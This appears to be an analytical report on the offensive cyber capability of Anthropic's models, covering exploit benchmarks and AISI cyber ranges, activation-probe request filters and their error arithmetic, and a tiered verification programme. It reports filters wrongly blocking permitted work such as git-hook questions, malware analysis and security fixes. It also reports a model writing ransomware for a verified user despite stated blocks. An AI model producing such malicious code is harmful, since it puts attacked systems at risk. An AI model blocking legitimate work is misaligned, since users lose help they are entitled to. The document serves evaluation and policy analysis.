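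In the Firefox test, the model gets a set of known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into a working exploit, with some of the browser's protections removed. In OSS-Fuzz, which has about 830 targets, the model gets a way into an open-source program but no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns the lowest grade for causing a crash and the highest for taking control of what the program does next. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack.

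Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at causing crashes in OSS-Fuzz, a task that maintainers and attackers share, but was well behind at finishing exploits. As in the worked example, general progress in programming raised the shared skills nearly to the stronger model's level, while the skills only attackers need lagged. Those skills still improved, and Opus 5 produced a complete Firefox exploit six times as often as Opus 4.8 without being deliberately trained to.

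This evidence is less clear than it looks, because Anthropic may have held down the cyber skill of Opus 4.8 in training, as it had tried to do with Opus 4.7. If so, some of the jump could come from dropping that treatment. The word "deliberately" also leaves open the possibility that some programming tasks happened to teach something about memory errors. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain a rise from two complete exploits to 99 in ExploitBench, and Anthropic reported large general gains over the same period. General skill probably accounts for most of the rise, though I would not put a number on it.

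The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic found the two comparable on many general tests, with Opus 5 sometimes ahead, so general ability does not obviously explain the gap. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi attributed the model's weakness in cyber offence "in part" to "avoiding relevant training". That explains the gap only if Mythos 5 had training that Opus 5 lacked, and Anthropic does not say this in its description of Opus 5's cyber training. Size is another possible explanation. In April, thezvi attributed Mythos Preview's unusually strong general results to its extra size, and a larger model may be better at the long chains of steps that an exploit requires.

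A developer can limit a model's cyber skill by leaving cyber tasks out of training or by removing the skill. If the developer only leaves out the tasks, the model still gains whatever cyber skill comes with general ability, and that amount grows with each better model. Removal means pushing the skill below that level and keeping it there while the rest of the model improves. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.7 could describe either approach. "Efforts to differentially reduce" sounds like removal, but if earlier Opus models had practised on cyber tasks, dropping those tasks would also fit the description. In that case, Anthropic might have treated Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 in much the same way but described the treatment differently.

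Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 in some tests despite its lack of cyber training, so Anthropic added safeguards to make it safe for the public. These were much like the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and blocked most offensive requests by default.

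## What the tests show about the gap

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview the same three cyber tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines advanced AI models, also tested all three models on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview did much better than both Opus models on every test hard enough to show a difference. The two Opus models usually had similar results.

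### What each test asks for

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. In each one, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Anthropic used 35 of them because of infrastructure limits. It reports pass@1, the share of challenges a model solves on a single try, averaged over at least ten trials of each.

CyberGym is closer to ordinary security work. Each of its 1,507 tasks is based on a flaw previously found in real open-source software. The model gets a general description of the flaw and has to locate and trigger it. Crashing the program through some other flaw does not count. Each model gets one try per task.

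The Firefox test uses version 147 of the browser, whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. In each trial, the model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 discovered and is told which group to start from. There are five trials for each group, or 250 in total. The model scores 1 if it reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which the browser's JavaScript normally cannot do. It scores 0.5 for partial control, such as a crash it can steer. Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines a compromised web page, so even a perfect score does not represent a complete attack on a real Firefox user.

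Anthropic ran these three tests with extended thinking off and effort at the default setting, but the models could still write out their reasoning with a separate tool. The scores measure the models themselves, and Anthropic later confirmed that it got Opus 4.7's CyberGym result without the filters that block cyber requests.

Anthropic added the ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz tests in May 2026 and published results for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but not for Opus 4.6. It later used both tests on Opus 5. In ExploitBench, the model sees the patch for each flaw and has 300 turns to build an exploit. It earns one point for each of 16 abilities that an attacker needs along the way. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find the flaws itself.

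AISI's test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The model starts with access to a company's network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps in nine groups, including scouting the network, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine, and working out how unfamiliar programs function. The model can use Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools.

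AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a person would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. It also warns that the range is easier than many real networks because nobody defends it, it lacks common security tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

The table gives the results for all three models.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
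|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: solved on a single try | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym: flaw reproduced on a single try | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72.4% |
| Firefox 147: at least partial control | 22.8% | 45.2% | 84.0% |
| ExploitBench: points out of 16 | not reported | 3.66 | 9.90 |
| OSS-Fuzz: took control of the program | not reported | 0 targets | 12 targets |
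| The Last Ones: attempts finished | 0 of 10 | none | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones: steps completed, out of 32 | 16 on average | fewer than Opus 4.6 | 22 on average |

The 84.0% for Mythos Preview in the Firefox test must include the 72.4% of trials that ended in full exploits, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. *Section 3*, an online summary that transcribes the charts in Anthropic's card, also treats 84.0% as the total. Mythos Preview therefore stopped at partial control in 11.6% of trials. It is less clear whether the partial figures for the two Opus models include their few full exploits, but this could change them by only about one percentage point.

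### Which differences could be chance

Opus 4.7 reproduced 73% of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws, but it might have done slightly better or worse on another 1,507 flaws of the same kind. The standard error measures this uncertainty. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For Opus 4.7, it is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,507), or about 1.1 percentage points, and it is about the same for the other two models.

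The difference between two uncertain scores is more uncertain than either score. For the two Opus models, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end*, a security blog's reading of Anthropic's launch chart, gives their scores as 73.8% and 73.1%. The gap of 0.7 points, or about 11 tasks, is less than half a standard error, so it is no evidence that Opus 4.7 got worse. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.7 by ten points, or about 150 tasks. That is between six and seven standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

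Cybench is too easy to be of much use here. Opus 4.7 scored 96%, or about 14 failures in 350 attempts, which a model would get by failing one challenge every time and another four times in ten. Anthropic called the difference from the other models negligible, which seems fair when one or two challenges could account for it. (thezvi gives Opus 4.6 the same 96%, but Anthropic's charts have it at 100%.) AISI's hardest challenges of this type leave more room for improvement. No model could solve any of them before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

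In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced two full exploits in 250 trials, Opus 4.7 produced three, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The difference of one exploit between the two Opus models could easily be chance, but Mythos Preview's lead is far too large for that. Opus 4.7 did achieve partial control more often than Opus 4.6, in 113 trials compared with 57. If all the trials were independent, that difference would be more than five standard errors.

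The trials are not really independent. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, but its rate of full exploits dropped from 72.4% to 4.4%. The 72.4% therefore shows that Mythos Preview could reliably pick out two very promising bugs and fully exploit them, not that it could exploit nearly three-quarters of the flaws. This is still alarming, because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

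Removing the two bugs also changed the order of the weaker models. According to *Section 3*, Opus 4.6's total fell from 15.2% to 7.6%, while that of Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. After reading a few of the transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and did better when it had to look elsewhere. A model's partial score can double or halve depending on how it handles a couple of bugs. Opus 4.7 may have doubled its score because it got better at exploitation in general, or because it learned to handle one of these bugs.

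The size of the improvement is also in doubt. Six weeks later, in the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 gained at least partial control in 35.2% of trials, ten points lower than before, and did not explain the change. It had reworded the middle grade, from a controlled crash to control of a register, a small store of data inside the processor. The rewording doesn't seem to explain the drop, because a stricter grade should have lowered the other models' scores too, and Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 both scored slightly higher. Even at 35.2%, Opus 4.7 is about three standard errors ahead of Opus 4.6, so it probably did improve at this part of the work, though its score perhaps rose by half rather than doubling.

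Mythos Preview finished AISI's range in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none of ten, but this difference could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model it had tested, completed 16.

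AISI tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, and Anthropic published the institute's conclusions. In its best attempt, Opus 4.7 completed steps that would take a human expert about five hours. The whole cyber range would take an expert more than ten hours (AISI's own account gives 20). The model scouted the network, moved between machines collecting login details, stole passwords from a browser, and broke into an internal wiki. Opus 4.6 had completed more steps, but the institute's summary does not give how many more, or how many attempts Opus 4.7 had.

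AISI's first results probably understate the lead of the model that Glasswing members received. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had an early internal version and a much stronger version from April, which members received. A newer version tested by AISI finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Cooling Tower simulates a network that controls industrial equipment, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed it.

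### How the setup changes the score

Anthropic first reported that Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym. Nine days later, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%. The model was the same, but Anthropic had adjusted the settings of the software that runs the test to draw out more of the model's cyber skill.

This seven-point rise is ten times as large as the difference between the two Opus models. If Anthropic had kept the old figure, Opus 4.7 would have seemed six points better than its predecessor, and readers would have concluded that the efforts to reduce its cyber skill had failed. The standard error does not reflect this problem, because it only covers chance variation in which tasks a model solves. A poor setup lowers a model's score on all the tasks, so adding more tasks does not correct for it.

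Anthropic's change also makes Mythos Preview's lead harder to measure. Mythos Preview's score stayed at 83% while Opus 4.6's rose, so the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 16 points to nine. Anthropic did not say whether it had retested Mythos Preview with the new settings. If it had not, the comparison favours the Opus models, and the real gap could be wider than ten points.

Better tools also improved results outside CyberGym. They raised Opus 4.6's rate of partial control in Firefox from 14.4% to 22.8%. In a non-security test of speeding up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard setup and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster with the standard setup. An older model with better tools can therefore beat a newer, stronger one with the standard setup, at least on a narrow task.

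For similar reasons, AISI described its results for Opus 4.7 as lower bounds on what the model can do. It cautioned that although Opus 4.7 did not finish the range, this does not mean the model is unable to attack a small, poorly secured company network from start to finish. It might succeed with more tokens, more attempts or a different network. Mythos Preview's results are also lower bounds, because AISI found that the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The tests are therefore better evidence of which model is more capable than of the limits of what a patient, well-funded attacker could do with Opus 4.7.

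### Did the reduction work?

Mythos Preview's lead is not enough to settle this, because the model is stronger than Opus 4.7 at nearly everything. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability and tracks how its best models' scores rise over time. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the trend set by earlier models, and Mythos Preview almost six points above it, which is about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

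The gap was also large before Opus 4.7 existed. Opus 4.6 was about nine points behind Mythos Preview on CyberGym and more than 71 points behind on full Firefox exploits. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it reported efforts to reduce the model's cyber skill. Since Opus 4.7 was not clearly worse than Opus 4.6 on either measure, those efforts at most kept the gap from narrowing.

If Anthropic held back cyber skill in particular, Opus 4.7 should have improved less at cyber tasks than at others. It did improve at programming. *Anthropic Opus 4.7*, from gentic.news, gives its score as 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end* puts the rise over Opus 4.6 at 10.9 points. Its score on CyberGym, a cyber test, did not rise. But ten points on one test may represent more progress than ten points on another, so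 a common scale would help in comparing them.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on research and engineering tasks unrelated to security. For each task, the last column of the table shows Opus 4.7's gain over Opus 4.6 as a percentage of Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6. In the compiler task, for example, Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 11.4 points higher, which gives 46%.

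| Task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of code | 190× | 372× | 399× | 87% |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.78 | 4.55 | 82% |
| Training a four-legged robot | 20.96 | 26.5 | 30.87 | 56% |
| Writing a compiler (hard tests passed) | 65.8% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 46% |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34× | 40.8× | 61.8× | 25% |
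| Firefox: at least partial control | 22.8% | 45.2% | 84.0% | 37% |
| Firefox: full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72.4% | 1% |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% | 83.1% | none |

On the general tasks, Opus 4.7 covered between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the distance from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but it covered none on CyberGym and almost none on full exploits. This is fairly good evidence that cyber skill lagged behind, although the exact percentages aren't very reliable. Some of the general scores are the best result from several runs, and the 87% figure holds only if you ignore the experimental setup in which Opus 4.6 reached 427 times.

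AISI's range provides further evidence of a lag, from outside Anthropic. Opus 4.7 completed fewer steps in the range's network than Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic advertised it as better at long tasks with many stages, like this one. However, AISI tested a pre-release version, and the difference could be luck if the model had only a few attempts.

Opus 4.7's slight drop on CyberGym may have been accidental. *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end* calls it "a business decision, not a training accident", but its only evidence is that a stronger, restricted model exists. The same chart shows a larger drop in agentic search, where a model looks for information by browsing the web in many steps. Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, 4.4 points below Opus 4.6. It was also slightly worse than Opus 4.6 at designing biological sequences. Anthropic did not say it had tried to reduce either skill, so it seems that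 an upgrade can make a model worse at some skills by accident.

Anthropic's test setup may also have put Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage. Anthropic warned customers that the new model takes instructions more literally, that prompts written for earlier models can give unexpected results, and that users should adjust their prompts and software. If Anthropic ran the cyber tests with prompts tuned on Opus 4.6, this could have lowered Opus 4.7's scores. Anthropic had just raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score by seven points by improving the settings, but it did not say whether it had also looked for the best settings for Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7's general gains come partly from thinking for longer, tests with extended thinking switched off would miss some of them.

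A limit in CyberGym itself is a less likely explanation, because Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.8 later scored 78.8%, so scores above 73% were possible. Some of the tasks may still be impossible, which would bring good models' scores closer together near the top.

No simple account of what Anthropic did fits all the test results. CyberGym tests skills that maintainers and attackers share, so if Anthropic had reduced only the skills specific to attackers, CyberGym scores could still have risen along with programming ability. A broad reduction that kept CyberGym scores flat should also have limited partial control in Firefox, but Opus 4.7 clearly improved there. Anthropic might have used a method that happened to affect the two tests differently, or it may have made a small reduction in an upgrade that would have improved some skills more than others anyway.

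The training probably held back Opus 4.7's cyber skill somewhat, since the model made no progress on CyberGym or AISI's range while improving at most other things. But the evidence comes from only a few tests, and a test setup that suited the model poorly could explain much of the result. If Opus 4.7 had closed as much of the gap with Mythos Preview on CyberGym as it did on the general tasks, it would have scored between 76% and 82%. On that rough estimate, the training lowered its score by three to nine points, which could be most of the ten-point gap between the two models on that test.

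The same estimate does not work for full Firefox exploits. If Opus 4.7 had covered even a quarter of the distance to Mythos Preview, it would have succeeded in almost a fifth of the trials. But Opus 4.8, which achieved partial control much more often, completed an exploit in only 8.8% of trials. Models seem to get much better at the early stages before they start to finish exploits. Unless Anthropic held back Opus 4.8 as well, Opus 4.7 would probably have finished very few exploits even without being held back, and nearly all of its 71-point gap with Mythos Preview would have remained.

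## Blocking requests and exempting verified professionals

Anthropic measured Opus 4.7's cyber skill without the filters it applied for customers. A customer who openly asked the model for an exploit in April 2026 would usually have received an error message. Security professionals who needed such help for their work could ask Anthropic, through its new Cyber Verification Program, to lift some of the blocks.

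### From a request to a block

Suppose a customer asks Claude Code to write an exploit. As Opus 4.7 processes the request, a probe classifier reads the model's internal activations. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each activation (a) by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The developer trains the probe's weights on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. If a request scores above a chosen threshold, the service stops the exchange. A low threshold catches more misuse but also stops more harmless requests. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation and a company can apply it to all its traffic. In a long programming session, the activations can also reflect earlier messages and any files the model has opened, so these may set off the probe even when the latest question would not.

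Anthropic used the same three categories for Opus 4.7 as it did to monitor Glasswing members, but it now blocked ordinary customers' requests flagged in either of the top two. The table gives Anthropic's example for each category. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

| Category | Example | Ordinary customers | Approved professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing a computer worm | Blocked | Blocked |
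| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Blocked | Allowed |
| Dual use | Detecting vulnerabilities | Allowed | Allowed |

thezvi noticed that Anthropic did not explain what it does when the probe for ordinary dual use flags something, since it doesn't block those exchanges. He presumed that the company keeps track of them in some way. He also thought the filters were the most important part of the card's cyber section.

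The filters work separately from the model's own refusals. Anthropic trains its models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines writes a reply explaining why, while a block from the filters appears as an error with a link to the company's usage policy. Opus 4.7 refused 0.28% of sensitive but acceptable requests of all kinds, compared with 0.71% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A customer could therefore get fewer refusals from the new model and still run into more blocks.

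In about 700 test exchanges on borderline subjects, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 also took users' stated purposes at face value more readily than Opus 4.6 did. One tester wanted a script for a security talk that would look like malware but do nothing harmful. Opus 4.6 declined and suggested existing teaching tools, while Opus 4.7 wrote the script. Anthropic's experts thought the information in such exchanges was too general to do much harm by itself. But a model that believes users more readily depends more on the filters to stop attackers.

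### What the filters do to the test scores

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card gives results for both Opus models with the default filters on and off. OSS-Fuzz grades run from 0.2 (a crash) to 1.0 (full control).

| Test | Opus 4.7, filters off | Opus 4.7, filters on | Opus 4.8, filters off | Opus 4.8, filters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaw reproduced on a single try | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
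| Firefox: at least partial control | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: highest grade on any target | 0.8 | 0.4 at most | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The filters lowered Opus 4.7's CyberGym score by 66 points. Its training probably lowered the score by three to nine points, according to the rough estimate in the previous section. The version available to ordinary customers scored 76 points below Mythos Preview, and the filters account for most of that gap. However, Opus 4.7 produced full Firefox exploits in only 1.2% of trials with the filters off, so the filters had almost nothing left to block there.

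The filters probably perform worse against real attackers than on these tests, because the test tasks are open requests for an exploit or a way to trigger a flaw, and an attacker has reason to be less open. The scores also don't measure how well the filters tell attackers from defenders, because the test tasks don't come from people with good or bad intentions.

With the filters on, Opus 4.7 lost about nine-tenths of its successes on CyberGym, and Opus 4.8 lost nearly all of its own. This should worry defenders because CyberGym tests work close to vulnerability detection, which Anthropic's rules allow by default. Maintainers also have to find and trigger a reported flaw to confirm it. Anthropic may count building an input that triggers a flaw as the start of exploit development. If so, its rules allow some steps of an ordinary repair and block others.

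The length of these tasks may also explain part of the drop, because a model sends and receives many messages during each one and the filters can flag any of them. If the filters flagged a hypothetical 5% of messages and a single flag ended the attempt, a model that needed 50 messages would finish only about 8% of its attempts (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08).

The filters reduced OSS-Fuzz results somewhat less. Opus 4.8 reached the 0.4 grade, meaning it could make a program write outside its proper memory, on 18.1% of targets with the filters off and 4.9% with them on. About a quarter of these results therefore remained with the filters on, even though they go further than detecting a flaw.

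### Why most blocks can hit harmless requests

When misuse is rare, a filter can classify nearly every request correctly and still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. The following numbers are invented, because the cyber sections of the cards for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not give the filters' error rates.

Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

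| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Answered | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Of the 10,940 blocks, 9,990 are of harmless requests, or 91%. In general, if m is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

harmless share of blocks = f(1 − m) / (cm + f(1 − m))

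Even if the filter caught every malicious request, 91% of its blocks would still be mistaken. Reducing the rate of false alarms helps much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it would block 999 of them, and just over half of all blocks would be mistaken. The developer needs a better classifier to achieve this, since raising the threshold alone would let more malicious requests through.

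A 1% error rate also feels higher to someone who uses the model all day. If each harmless request had an independent 1% chance of being blocked, about 39% of 50-request sessions would include at least one block. The errors probably cluster, though, so someone who works on login systems or network code may see blocks often, while someone designing a shopping site may never see one.

The arithmetic counts every harmless request that the filter stops as an error, but some of these blocks are intentional. When a penetration tester asks for an exploit, the probe correctly classifies the request as exploit development. A better classifier would not help the tester, because the text doesn't reveal who wrote it. Anthropic uses the Cyber Verification Program to get other evidence about the sender. Malicious requests should be much rarer among people whose identity and job the company has checked,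 so blocking their exploit requests would stop almost nothing but legitimate work.

How much inconvenience is reasonable depends on how much harm the blocks prevent. The blocks on Opus 4.7 probably didn't prevent much, because the model was no better at hacking than Opus 4.6, which was already public. The filters were mainly a trial, and Anthropic said in the model's system card that it would use what it learned to extend its detection of cyber misuse.

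### Complaints from users

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described running into the new filters in April after asking Claude Code to help him find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks. Git is the tool most programmers use to track changes to their code, and hooks are scripts that it runs automatically, for example before it saves a change. The service blocked his question as "violative cyber content" and gave him a link to apply for the programme.

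Helton was asking about the options of a standard tool, and programmers use hooks every day to check their code. A classifier might still flag the subject, because attackers are also interested in anything that runs commands automatically. If the probe classified this as exploit development, the subject triggered it more than the request itself.

In late May, AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that Claude Code had refused to discuss a worm that targeted Claude Code itself. The newsletter's writer wanted to know how the worm stole login credentials, including which files it searched and which servers it contacted. Defenders need these details to detect infections and block the worm's connections. The question was about analysing existing malware, not writing it, although the two subjects share most of their vocabulary.

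The aggregator PulseAugur carried a Reddit user's complaint that the filters were disrupting ordinary programming. For months, the user had described features for Claude to write and then had Claude secure the code. Now the filters were blocking the second step, apparently because the sessions turned up vulnerabilities. If this account is accurate, the filters made the user less safe by leaving them with flaws that Claude had written and could probably have fixed.

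The three complaints show which subjects caused trouble, but not how often this happened. People write about blocked requests, not the thousands that go through, and only Anthropic has the full count. Helton's question and the Reddit user's repairs seem to have been misclassified. The newsletter's question is closer to the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, and Anthropic later made malware analysis one of the activities it allows for verified defenders.

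Some customers could not get an exemption through the platform where they used Claude. Opus 4.7 was on sale through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI from its first day, but the exemption programme was not available on either for at least part of the period before October. Users of coding tools and other apps that run on Claude could apply only if the app took part in the programme, and not all did. A security team that bought Claude through its usual cloud supplier might therefore have had to open a separate account with Anthropic to apply.

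### Anthropic's response

In a help page from before October, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic wrote that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. It said it was working to reduce both problems and offered a form for reports and appeals.

In an email on 2 September, Anthropic (2026) told a member of the programme what to do about a suspected false alarm. The member should first check that the block was in the organisation Anthropic had approved, and that the work was within the approved dual-use activities. If so, the member could send in the details, and staff would review that block. This is a reasonable way to collect examples for improving a classifier, but it helps less when someone is responding to an attack and needs an answer within minutes.

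Anthropic changed both the rules and the filters when it released Claude Opus 5 in July. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the new safeguards let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write, because finding bugs in your own code is central to secure development. The safeguards still blocked users from looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. People who have only the compiled program are more often outsiders, though some are defenders examining malware or testing a supplier's product.

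NeuralTrust described the rule on source code as a loosening of restrictions. But Opus 4.7's written rules had already allowed vulnerability detection and did not mention compiled programs, so the new rules may have been stricter for some users. The CyberGym results suggest that the earlier filters had blocked much of this work, so the change may have mattered more in practice than the written rules imply.

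Opus 5 also had a second check. A probe still screened all traffic, but it now passed flagged conversations to a language model trained as a classifier, which could examine them more closely. In the invented example above, this classifier would examine 10,940 requests instead of a million. If it confirmed 95% of the malicious ones and cleared 90% of the harmless ones, about 1,900 blocks would remain, and the share of blocks that fell on harmless requests would drop from 91% to 53%. The filters would wrongly block far fewer requests, but they would miss about 97 malicious ones instead of 50.

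### The verification programme before October 2026

Anthropic offered the Cyber Verification Program for work such as vulnerability research, penetration testing and red-teaming, in which a team imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences. The programme was free and at first had a single level of access. Approval lifted the blocks on high-risk dual-use work, including exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools.

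Approval did not lift the blocks on prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware and stealing data on a large scale. Anthropic said that nobody could get these blocks adjusted "via self-serve application". That wording does not rule out other arrangements, such as the one Glasswing members already had for Mythos Preview.

Customers who bought Claude directly from Anthropic applied through an online portal, which only an organisation's authorised administrators could use. Customers of Microsoft Foundry filled in a form with their account identifiers. Anthropic aimed to reply within two business days. It tied each approval to one organisation's account, so the blocks would apply again if an employee switched to a personal account.

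Members also had to let Anthropic retain their data. Companies with sensitive code often arrange for an AI supplier to store none of their data, and Anthropic told API customers with such an arrangement to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Without stored records, Anthropic would find it hard to investigate a member who misused the exemption.

Helton got approval a few days after registering. He compared the scheme to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify each customer's identity, learn their normal activity, and examine risky customers more closely. He did not know whether Anthropic was acting out of concern for safety or to protect itself from lawsuits over attacks that used its models.

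He wrote that the verification process "wasn't exactly robust" and that after his approval Claude Code had written ransomware for him, which Anthropic had said it would always block. He did not report testing the code, so it's unclear how dangerous it was. But his experience suggests that the filters made mistakes in both directions, stopping a question about git hooks and later letting through ransomware. The second mistake is more serious, because the case for exempting professionals depends partly on the remaining blocks working.

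### Three levels of access from October 2026

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers for its newest models. Its ordinary filters were getting stricter at the time. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model to launch with cyber safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. The table summarises the tiers from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

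| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, writing rules to detect attacks, checking and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red-teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
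| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at times of high demand | None |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so others can't use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent.

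The change both helps and limits independent researchers. All three tiers include Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1. In April, only organisations that Anthropic had selected could use a Mythos model. Since October, an individual with a paid subscription and a passport has been able to apply for access, and might have an answer in two days. But approval under the old programme lifted the blocks on developing exploits. On the newest models, lifting them requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. An independent researcher can use Claude to confirm that a vulnerability is real, but may not get its help in showing how far an attacker could take it.

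Anthropic asks for more evidence at each level. Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one has to provide all of the following:

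- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised qualifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A company's own red team has to show that the company runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements should keep out people who invent a company to get access. They protect less well against a dishonest employee at a real testing firm, because they establish that the firm is genuine but reveal little about what each employee will do.

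An account that can produce exploits is a target for theft, so Anthropic requires members of the higher tiers to run background checks and to use devices that the organisation controls and login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). Defense Access has lighter rules, but from 15 December it too will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to Claude.

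A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work, such as a report or corrected code. In early October, Anthropic was not yet considering products that customers operate themselves. By November it was accepting applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers write their own prompts remained excluded, presumably because they would give unverified people the abilities that Anthropic had approved for the firm.

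The programme now covers Google's cloud platforms as well as Microsoft's. Amazon Bedrock is still a partial exception because it does not support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme normally requires. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention, so those willing to let Anthropic keep their data have to wait. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the retained records in cloud infrastructure they control.

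In an earlier October version of its help page, Anthropic explained why it might reject an organisation that does real security work. It considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses, and whether the laws the organisation operates under could force it to share access. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. Glasswing members, which Anthropic selected in the spring, skip that review for current models.

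## How the tiered release fits Anthropic's safety policy

The RSP did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview or to limit Opus 4.7's help with hacking. The policy covers catastrophic risks, and in April 2026 its list of these risks did not include people using a model to attack computer systems. Anthropic still had to assess both models under the policy, and its case for releasing Opus 4.7 relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos Preview.

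### What the policy required in April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had been in force for five days, since 2 April. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it. It uses "catastrophic" only for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

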